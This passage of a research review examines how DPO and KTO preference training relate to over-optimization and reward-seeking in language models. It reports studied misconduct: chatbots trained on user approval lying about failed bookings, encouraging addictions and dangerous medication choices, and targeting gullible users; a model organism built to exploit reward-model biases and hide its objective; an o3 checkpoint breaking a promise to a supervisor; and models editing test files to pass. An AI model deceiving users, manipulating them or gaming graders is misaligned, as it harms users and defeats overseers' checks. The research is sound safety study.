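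A wide gap in quality isn't enough either. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The benefit grew with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale and then leveled off. The student got worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were preferred over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In these pairings, both responses were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers.

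### Training past the peak

Soon after DPO appeared in 2023, some safety researchers guessed that it had made reward hacking implicit but had not removed it. The obvious test was to repeat with DPO the experiments that had measured over-optimization against reward models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran such a test on summarization in 2024 and found that win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference.

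With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this hump roughly followed

win rate ≈ d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Earlier researchers had found the same form for policies trained against reward models. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and beyond that point further movement lowers quality. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, most runs with a loose constraint did best after about a quarter of the data and became worse as they saw the rest, so the decline did not require repeated passes over the same pairs.

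Length accounted for part of the drift. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues sampled summaries from each trained model and measured how well length alone predicted the log-ratio. Length explained more of the variation in small models and in models held close to the reference policy. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference policy, relies on the simplest feature that separates winners from losers. Penalizing length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so other features must have been involved.

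Response length remains a practical problem. Ettinger and colleagues found that their unfiltered preference pairs favored longer responses. Controlling length during DPO somewhat lowered Olmo 3's benchmark scores at that stage, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

DPO and RLHF have similar over-optimization curves, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, describes their patterns as identical. The causes probably differ, though. The usual explanation for RLHF is that the reward model gives mistaken scores to the policy's unusual responses, and offline DPO has no such scores.

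Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues instead blame the freedom that the loss leaves for responses nobody compared. A preference dataset might contain 60,000 labels, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about 10^470 different 100-token responses.

An experiment tested this on a toy problem with three choices at each step and a single preference between two sequences. A small recurrent network learned to imitate the preferred sequence and was then trained with each of the three losses. In every case, the probabilities of both sequences in the pair fell, and substantial probability moved to sequences outside the pair.

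The guess from 2023 was therefore right about the hump, but the hump is weak evidence of reward-seeking. A model can pass the peak without any belief about a grader, because training pushed it in a direction that the labels barely constrained.

### When both responses become less likely

Training often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. This sounds like a malfunction, but some of it is unavoidable when the reference policy has already learned to imitate responses like the chosen ones. The average log-ratio on those responses is then roughly

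average, over responses from the reference policy, of log [π / π_ref] = −KL(π_ref, π)

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. In the earlier example with three responses, the policy moved from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its average log-ratio on the reference policy's responses is −0.09, even though it now favors the best response more strongly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely and fell only later.

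In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained larger models, Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R, and used a reward model to compare them with other companies' models. They also found no simple relationship: neither a higher probability for the chosen responses nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses reliably improved the win rate. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with a decline after about 1,000 steps. Models that kept a high probability for the chosen responses recalled facts better, while a slightly lower probability made the output more varied and improved performance on new prompts.

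A probability that is too low is also harmful. Shi, Land and colleagues identify two warning signs in the model's predictions for the next token. In the first, the ten most likely tokens together lose probability, so sampling becomes more random. In the second, the spread of probability among those ten widens for a while and then begins to narrow. At that point, other tokens are overtaking the ones in the chosen responses.

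Success on the training objective is therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned. A model can separate the two responses in every pair by a large margin and still write worse answers than before. To find out whether DPO taught the intended standard, developers have to read what the model writes.

### Getting worse with perfect labels

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that even a large amount of clean data may not solve these problems. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A real network has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so changing one probability also changes others. DPO then finds the closest fit to the true preferences that the network can express, but which fit is closest depends on the pairs the developers compared.

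Their example has three responses and a policy with one adjustable number θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C, so the policy can't make A more likely without making B less likely. Suppose that B is the best response, but nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Graders prefer A to C 73% of the time, as their true rewards imply. To match this, DPO makes θ equal to 1/β. With β = 2:

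| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| Probability before DPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Probability after DPO | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |

The best response has become the least likely one, even though every label follows the true preferences and the supply of labels is unlimited. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would move θ the other way, because lowering θ raises the average reward. Nothing in the example resembles exploiting a grader. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss to account for what the policy can't express, and it beat ordinary DPO at matching human preferences on new data.

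*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under ideal optimization. When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal behavior, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Generating fresh pairs during training doesn't always close this gap. DPO has the advantage when the policy can represent the ideal behavior but the reward model can't represent the true reward. Over-optimization and misfit can therefore occur whether or not training uses scores.

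Researchers are still working on corrections for over-optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes reweighting the data, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes another correction. The simplest precaution is a large β, but it may cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training makes reward hacking worse in reasoning models when online training follows.

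### How well the log-ratio picks winners

The log-ratio of a DPO model tends to rank unfamiliar responses poorly. One might expect it to rank them well if the model had a general aim of winning comparisons, because such a model would presumably need to recognize which responses win.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark in which the better response depends on what the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and a set of prompts, each written to suit one of the four. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Two of the judges they tested are useful to compare because they come from the same underlying model, one with DPO and the other as an ordinary reward model:

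| Judge | Correct on pairs | Best of four identified |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward model on pairs (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tülu 3 reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 DPO model | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The DPO model does only slightly better than guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the items test sensitivity to style more than general quality, so the figures may not hold in ordinary use. But to please different graders, a model would need something close to the ability to adapt to each user's preferences, and the log-ratio shows little sign of that ability.

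*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, attributes the gap partly to DPO having to learn to write good answers, which it argues is harder than recognizing them. It also argues that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well, and that learning through the probabilities of a large vocabulary is inefficient. Shi, Zhou and colleagues give a statistical reason, using a constructed task in which only k of d features affect the reward. In this task, DPO's error after n comparisons is at least of order d/n, whereas a separate reward model can exploit the small number of relevant features and reach an error of order √(k log d / n). With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 10,000 comparisons, these bounds are about 1 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

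Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the first explanation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The trained model's log-ratio was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, while an ordinary reward model scored the valid route higher in 98.0%. But the trained model never produced a valid route when asked to write one.

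This is mathematically possible because a margin requires only a relative change in probability. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. If the reference policy had one chance in a trillion of writing a valid route, multiplying that by 22,000 would raise it to only about one in 45 million.

Razin and colleagues think that the log-ratio depends too much on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of a response, using one final layer. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one also changes the score of the other. The log-ratio instead comes from the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose "Yes" beats "No" in training and the test compares "Sure" with "Nope". The researchers prove that if the internal representations stay fixed, training doesn't change the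 difference between the log-ratios of "Sure" and "Nope", so the two stay tied. With longer responses, the log-ratio can favor the wrong one, because making one phrase more likely takes probability from other phrases that would fit in the same place, including its paraphrases.

One experiment compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's log-ratio, using statements that a model could agree or disagree with. In the training pairs, every chosen response expressed agreement in one of four wordings, and every rejected response expressed disagreement. Both methods ranked the responses perfectly in their original wordings. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still perfect, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time.

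The gap is less extreme with ordinary data, and it sometimes reverses. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of judge from six small language models, using UltraFeedback:

| Test | Reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Each pair of judges started from the same language model and learned from the same labels with the same loss, differing only in how they turned the network's output into a score. The network can therefore contain information about what wins that isn't reflected in its log-ratio. The ratio measures how much more likely the policy has become to write one exact text, not the policy's estimate of how well that text would do with a grader. Similarly, a lawyer may know which of two briefs a judge will prefer even if she would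 have been unlikely to write either.

The ratio's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the model writes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two among models of the same size. Low scores on benchmarks such as RMGAP are therefore weak evidence against reward-seeking. A more direct test would be to ask a DPO model to predict a grader's verdict in words, or to train a simple classifier to predict it from the model's frozen internal representations. If the predictions were accurate, researchers would still have to find out whether the model used them when writing its own answers.

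## Experiments in which the model's own responses are judged

When a model learns only from answers that other models wrote, judgments of those answers can't reinforce whatever led it to write its own. They can when the model's own answers are judged and it is trained on the results over repeated rounds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot this way on its users' approval, using a close relative of DPO. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was lying to users and encouraging their addictions.

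### Thumbs in place of pairs

Companies that run chatbots mostly have thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on single answers, and rarely have a user's comparison of two answers to the same question. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method designed for ratings of single answers. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point.

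KTO keeps the implicit reward r̂ from DPO and compares it with a reference point z. If both kinds of label have equal weight, the loss on a single response is

thumbs up: 1 − σ(r̂(response) − z)

thumbs down: 1 − σ(z − r̂(response))

where z is β × KL(policy, reference policy). This is also the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, so a thumbs-up pushes a response above the policy's average and a thumbs-down pushes it below. Calculating z exactly would require many fresh responses, so KTO estimates it from mismatched prompts and answers in the same training batch.

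In the worked example for DPO, the chosen response had an implicit reward of 0.1 and the rejected response had one of −0.3. With z = 0.05, the KTO loss is 0.49 for the chosen response with a thumbs-up and 0.41 for the rejected response with a thumbs-down, both down from 0.50 at the start. KTO could train on either response without the other.

The two methods also treat difficult examples differently. DPO's gradient weight approaches 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected response. KTO's weight peaks at 0.25 when a response's implicit reward equals the reference point, and falls toward zero as the reward moves away in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this decline protects the model from mislabeled examples but may also make it ignore correct ones that are hard to learn.

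KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when the researchers made KTO's training data by splitting preference pairs. In one test, they kept only one response per prompt, so no pairs remained. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on this data won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's target answers. With DPO on the full pairs, it won 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

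### A chatbot trained on approval

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the current model talked with thousands of users simulated by another language model, which also rated each reply from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 opening situations for these conversations, and no run used the same one twice. The researchers gave the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. One pass of KTO on these labels produced the model for the next round.

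| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not hearing about errors (the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this) | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
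| Risky decisions | Having taken the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree with even the most extreme views |

In one conversation about a risky decision, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model replies that one missed dose won't make much difference.

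The researchers wrote these tastes into the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment can't measure how often real people reward such replies. It does show that the training loop can find harmful behavior that the starting model almost never displayed. The loop explored only through ordinary random variation in the model's replies, and the replies that the simulated users rated highest often conflicted with the model's safety training.

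In some runs, GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. In the therapy and politics settings, the remaining conversations were much milder than the model's typical output, yet the model still became consistently harmful. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary on LessWrong, suggests that the model extrapolated from cases where a slightly more harmful reply was preferred over a slightly less harmful one. This resembles the DPO model that was trained to prefer three headings over two and went on to write 81. In both cases, training can push behavior far beyond its examples without the model having any goal of pleasing a grader.

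The same filter had a different effect in the booking setting. The model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which the filter often missed. Adding standard safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on public safety tests, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy, factual questions | Toxicity |
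|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users swayable | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users swayable | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The model trained with safety data looked better than the original on both tests, but it still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting.

### When only 2% of users can be swayed

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting with both swayable users, who rewarded support for the habit, and users who rewarded advice against it. The prompt included a short profile of each user, with traits such as "Believes the chatbot's advice is infallible."

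Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else ordinary advice. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote two prompts in which a restaurant owner named Mateo asks for help with his temper. The prompts differ only in the character traits listed in his profile. The model offers to explore the causes of one Mateo's anger, but tells the other that his staff and family are weak and to blame for the problem.

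According to the LessWrong summary, the share of swayable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the model treated them. The researchers suspect that the number of examples matters more than the share, since 2% of a round of 4,000 conversations is still 80 conversations. The conference version of the paper (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) adds that targeting depends partly on how easy these users are to recognize.

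They tested this with populations in which half the users were swayable. In one version, the only clue to who was swayable was the user's favorite color, which was red for swayable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group faster than it did when the profile described users as gullible. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with swayable users and 20% of those with the others.

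### What the model wrote about its reasons

After training, the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before it replied, and to keep asking itself why until it reached the root of its motivation. Training had not included written reasoning. The model most often argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts, and in one of the others it reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right."

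Occasionally the model wrote about exploiting the user. For a woman considering a handbag that cost more than her rent, it wrote that she was highly influenced by its opinions and that it would use this to its advantage. The reasons it gave included making her feel good and making her dependent on it. The printed examples contain no plan to get a high rating.

That is weak evidence against reward-seeking, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. The open talk of exploitation is weak evidence for it, because the researchers pressed the model for deep motives in their instructions and it may have invented some. Writing out its reasoning also changed what the model did. In the booking setting, it stopped making up information but still hid the error.

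### Seeking approval or following a cue

The trained model treats people differently depending on what they reward, which comes close to seeking the grader's approval. But KTO could also have taught it a simple rule, such as "encourage users who like red", which it could follow without any concept of approval. The color result makes this explanation more plausible, because the model didn't need to understand why anyone was easy to sway. (Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the model more careful at first.) In the therapy setting, the model's instructions were to help its patient and didn't mention ratings.

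A model trained only on the risky-decision setting also lied consistently about bookings when the researchers tested it in that setting. A rule about one trait and one kind of reply can't explain this. The model had apparently learned something broader, which could be a goal of winning approval or a general habit of giving people good news.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing who rates the conversation. They would pair the trained model with a user who likes red and wants encouragement, but tell the model that a doctor will do the rating. A model following the color cue or trying to please the user would still encourage the user, while a model seeking a favorable verdict would switch to careful advice. The original experiment couldn't separate pleasing the user from seeking a favorable verdict, because the user was always the grader. Højmark and colleagues use tests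 of this general kind on other models.

### From thumbs to pairs

The LessWrong summary describes KTO as "basically just DPO" without the need for pairs, and early experiments by Williams and colleagues give some support for treating the two as similar here. The experiments used *expert iteration*, which fine-tunes the model to imitate its highest-rated conversations and ignores the rest. The results were similar to KTO's, though training was slower and less reliable, so the harmful behavior doesn't depend on KTO's particular loss, or even on having negative examples. The researchers blame the feedback itself and expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

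However, neither method compares two replies to the same user. A thumbs-up is formally an absolute label, but in this experiment it meant that a conversation ranked near the top of all conversations, which involved different users and problems. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that information from such comparisons between conversations can matter. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves preferences within that prompt unchanged, but it can change the values that KTO assigns to the responses.

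This could matter a lot for the 2% result. Swayable users initially got careful advice, which they rated badly, so their conversations would tend to fall near the bottom of the ranking. The thumbs-down group was 6.25% of all conversations. If it included every swayable user's conversation, 2% of users would supply 32% of the thumbs-down labels, compared with 2% of the pairs under DPO with one pair per user.

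Training would probably push the model in the same direction. Given two replies to a swayable user, the more encouraging one would be preferred, and the model could learn through DPO to favor encouragement whenever the user's profile showed the relevant traits. Training might need more rounds or more users. Repeating the therapy experiment with two replies per user and ordinary DPO would test this.

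A model usually has less information about paid graders and automatic judges than about users. Williams and colleagues note that the model normally knows nothing about the individual annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Most DPO data also reflects roughly one set of tastes, so keeping track of who is judging would help the model little.

### Online and self-judged DPO

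Direct tests of whether online DPO teaches a model to game its judge are hard to find. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO avoids over-optimizing a reward model because training doesn't use one, but also can't explore new responses. Both points apply to offline DPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant, discriminator-guided DPO, in which a reward model labels new data during training. The model can then explore, and could learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

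*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the fully online form of its DPO-like method as vulnerable to reward hacking. As a compromise, it recommends having the model write a batch of responses, training it on them offline, and repeating this fewer than ten times, which it describes as much less likely to cause hacking. But the user-feedback experiment had the same structure, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Limiting the number of rounds therefore seems to offer little protection when the judge is this easy to please.

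*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) shows a simpler way for a judge's preference to spread through DPO. The study aimed to make a model's writing sound more like speech, and a language model labeled the pairs. The shorter answer won in 68% of the pairs on which the judgments agreed. Answers were 237 characters long before training, 151 after the first round and 75 after the second. They were still too short when the answers in each pair differed in length by at most 30 characters, because casual language tends to be brief. Adding a small amount of ordinary training to imitate the chosen answers restored much of the length. The judge's bias was already in the labels, so DPO could pass it on even if the model had no information about the judge.

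Self-judged DPO has a similar problem with length, in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues' bootstrapping method, which uses a model's implicit reward to rank its own responses, favored longer ones until they added a length penalty. The first round of DPO used UltraFeedback, where preferred and rejected responses were nearly balanced in length, so its labels were not an obvious source of the bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar finding that standard DPO's implicit reward is only weakly related to length on its training data but substantially related to it on the trained policy's own responses. Testing a self-judge on the old pairs can therefore miss a bias that appears when it ranks new responses.

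It isn't clear whether a live judge is harder to game when it compares responses instead of scoring them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that it is. It trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other with online DPO, and its judges compare responses because safety scores are subjective and poorly calibrated across contexts. Comparisons would help if a judge's scores drift, but not if the judge consistently prefers the wrong answer, as the swayable users did. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that DPO on unreliable comparisons over-optimizes easily and improves the model only with a large β, which also limits how much the model can learn.

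Researchers also can't detect gaming from the training loss, because the mismatch that Zhang and Ranganath found between DPO loss and win rate persists even when the model generates new responses for every pair. To detect gaming, they would need to track both the judge's verdicts and a separate measure of quality, and see whether the two diverge.

*Pessimism's Paradox* does track both, but only after DPO has ended. It trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then used policy-gradient training against three small reward models while measuring accuracy on math problems. Its measure of reward-hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. However, three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the gap between the reward models' scores and true accuracy was negative for most of the training. Even if the effect is real, the hacking came from reinforcement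 learning with explicit scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO with a live judge would have produced it.

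## Models trained on purpose to please a grader

Researchers can test whether DPO can produce a model that pleases its grader by trying to train one. A model deliberately given a disposition for study is called a *model organism*. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used DPO to make one in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The updates used no score, yet the model learned to do what, according to text it had been trained on earlier, reward models rate highly.

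### Planting the grader's tastes

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a public copy of a model that exploited flaws in reward models and hid the fact. Anthropic researchers had made the original earlier in 2025, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO for the copy because reinforcement learning is harder to run with open tools.

The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and trained it by ordinary next-token prediction on synthetic documents describing about fifty supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, Python code with camelCase variable names, and health advice that doesn't tell the reader to see a doctor. This stage gave the model beliefs about graders, but no preference label yet favored responses that acted on them.

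The researchers then built preference pairs from the model's own responses. The model wrote six responses to each prompt. For four of them, the researchers told it to maximize a reward model's score and supplied an opening line in which it began to plan how to exploit the biases. For the other two, they did neither. They kept only the final answers, without the planning. A language model then listed the biases each answer could have exploited and the biases it did exploit. An answer's score was the number of biases on both lists. The two highest-scoring answers became "chosen" and the two lowest became "rejected".

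Suppose the prompt asks for a hummus recipe. An answer that adds chocolate and calls for "2.0 cups" of chickpeas exploits two biases described in the documents, one toward chocolate in recipes and one toward needless decimal places. A normal recipe exploits none, so the chocolate version would be the chosen answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues held out five of the biases as a test, removing every training example in which the classifier found that one of them applied or could have applied. After training, they wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the five held-out ones and five from training, choosing situations where exploiting the bias would be plainly inappropriate. DPO increased exploitation of both the held-out biases and those from training.

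The important result is that the model also showed the held-out biases, which never appeared in its preference data. A habit of putting chocolate in recipes doesn't make a model more likely to adopt an unrelated quirk. The documents connected the quirks, so DPO seems to have strengthened a general tendency to do what the documents described.

### Why supervised training did worse

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, without using the low-scoring ones. The model then exploited the biases in the training data more, but it exploited the held-out biases less than it had before the imitation training, when it had only read the documents.

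In their explanation, the filter's classifier could remove an example only if it detected that a held-out bias could have applied, and it was probably worse at this than at detecting a bias that was present. The filter would therefore have left in some examples where the model could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating these examples teaches the model not to exploit that bias.

DPO avoids this problem because it learns from the difference between two answers. Suppose the model exploits a held-out bias in 20% of the answers where it could, and let h be the log-odds of doing so. Raising h lowers the log-probability of an answer without the bias at a rate of 0.2, so supervised training on that answer pushes h down in proportion to 0.2. In DPO, if neither answer has the bias, the push is proportional to −0.2 − (−0.2) = 0. The pair was built so that the chosen answer exploits more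 of the other biases, and that is the difference left to learn from. According to the researchers, the model learns from this contrast to exploit whatever biases apply, and this generalizes to the five it was never trained on.

If this is right, a better filter might remove the drop under supervised training, so the comparison is weak evidence that imitation can't teach a general aim. The filter's misses wouldn't explain the rise under DPO, though, because a pair in which neither response shows a held-out bias doesn't train the model to favor one.

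A study of a quite different ability found a similar difference between the methods. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a model can tell that researchers have added a signal for some concept, such as "bread", to its internal activity. The table gives the rate at which versions of Olmo 3.1 32B reported a signal that was there, minus the rate at which they reported one that wasn't:

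| Training | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released supervised checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Released DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then imitation of chosen responses | −13.5 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO | +14.4 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |

The last four rows used only 5,000 pairs. Training on any single subject area gave at least a small positive difference, and the effect remained when any one subject was removed, so no particular group of examples was responsible. The result makes it more believable that DPO can teach something general that imitating the same chosen responses does not, although detecting an added signal isn't reward-seeking.

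### How far the result goes

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their model a lot of help. It read about the biases before DPO, so it didn't have to discover what its grader rated highly. Many of the answers were generated under an instruction to seek a high score, and the researchers sorted them by a score that counted exactly the behavior they wanted. Ordinary preference data lacks these features, or at least has them less reliably.

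The instruction matters because the chosen answers probably came mostly from the model when it was trying to please a reward model, and the rejected ones from the same model when it wasn't. The researchers report that the model exploited the biases less successfully without the instruction. These pairs resemble Olmo 3's strong-over-weak pairs, except that the answers differ in what the model was asked to aim at instead of in the size of the model that wrote them. DPO may have trained that difference into the model. If so, the experiment shows that DPO can make a prompted disposition permanent, which is easier than creating one.

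It is also unclear whether the model is trying to please reward models in particular. The same collection of documents described all the quirks, so a model that had learned to act out anything in those documents would pass the held-out test too. To check, one could train another model on the same pairs, but first give it documents saying that newspaper editors, rather than reward models, favor the quirks. If it picked up the held-out quirks just as readily, the first model's belief about reward models would explain little of its behavior.

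Sheshadri and colleagues showed a model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer some feature, such as bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer had the feature. In control versions, the news article attributed the preference to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. Llama adopted the reward models' preferences only slightly more often than those in the controls, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original model, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points during training.

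This result is the strongest reason to doubt that the DPO model seeks reward. If it sought a grader's approval, it should respond to a newly reported preference as much as to one it had learned earlier. However, a model may discount a claim in a news article, and the original model differed in its underlying network as well as its training. The weak result could therefore be due to Llama, DPO or the test.

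The network's internal activity gives some evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features. One feature was active when the model gave country populations in parentheses, added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models. In the original Llama, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning. The researchers chose this feature from the 20 most active, and they didn't report switching it off to see whether the quirks stopped, so it may accompany the behavior without causing it. They examined it after further DPO had trained the model to hide its objective.

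### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test would change the model's beliefs about the grader more thoroughly than a news article can. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They also start with synthetic documents, but use them to measure a disposition rather than to prepare the model to acquire one.

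They make two copies of the model they want to test. One copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers a certain feature of code and some other authority prefers its opposite. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Both then do the same programming tasks. If f is the feature, the *grader gap* is

rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers its opposite − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

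Suppose f is the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and its opposite is an ordinary loop. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

The second authority rules out the possibility that a model follows the grader's preferences only because it thinks users share them. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about only one authority at a time, and the results did not show whom the model was trying to please. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and began using comprehensions.

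The researchers used three pairs of coding styles: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. None concerns safety, so a model was unlikely to already have strong views about them. Besides the grader, the authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of articles, memos, manuals and similar text. The documents described what the authorities preferred but never showed an AI system complying, because the model might have imitated the example.

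Telling a model about the grader in the prompt would be simpler than training it to please one, but a capable model may recognize the test. One model, told what the grader preferred, saw this as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of graders isn't enough either. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, but reasoned openly about the grader in only 30–32%.

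A gap in percentage points also depends on the model's starting rate, since a rate of 95% can't rise much. Højmark and colleagues therefore usually report the gap in log-odds.

### The gap grows during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap against each of the three other authorities rose from the early to the late checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little when two of the other authorities were set against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on two other sets.

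The promise task also shows why this could matter for safety. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete the job. The documents for this test gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences between completing the task and being honest. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time when the beliefs were reversed. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, produced similar results.

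The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was given any documents, so the documents saying that the grader valued completion had little effect. The broken promises nearly disappeared when the documents said that the grader valued honesty. A developer who saw only this second result might conclude that the model was honest.

Reward hacking had an even clearer effect on coding style. Redwood Research had trained two open models by reinforcement learning on programming problems, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured these models and the unmodified originals. On comprehensions, averaged over the three other authorities, the gaps were:

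| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 2 points | 15 points |

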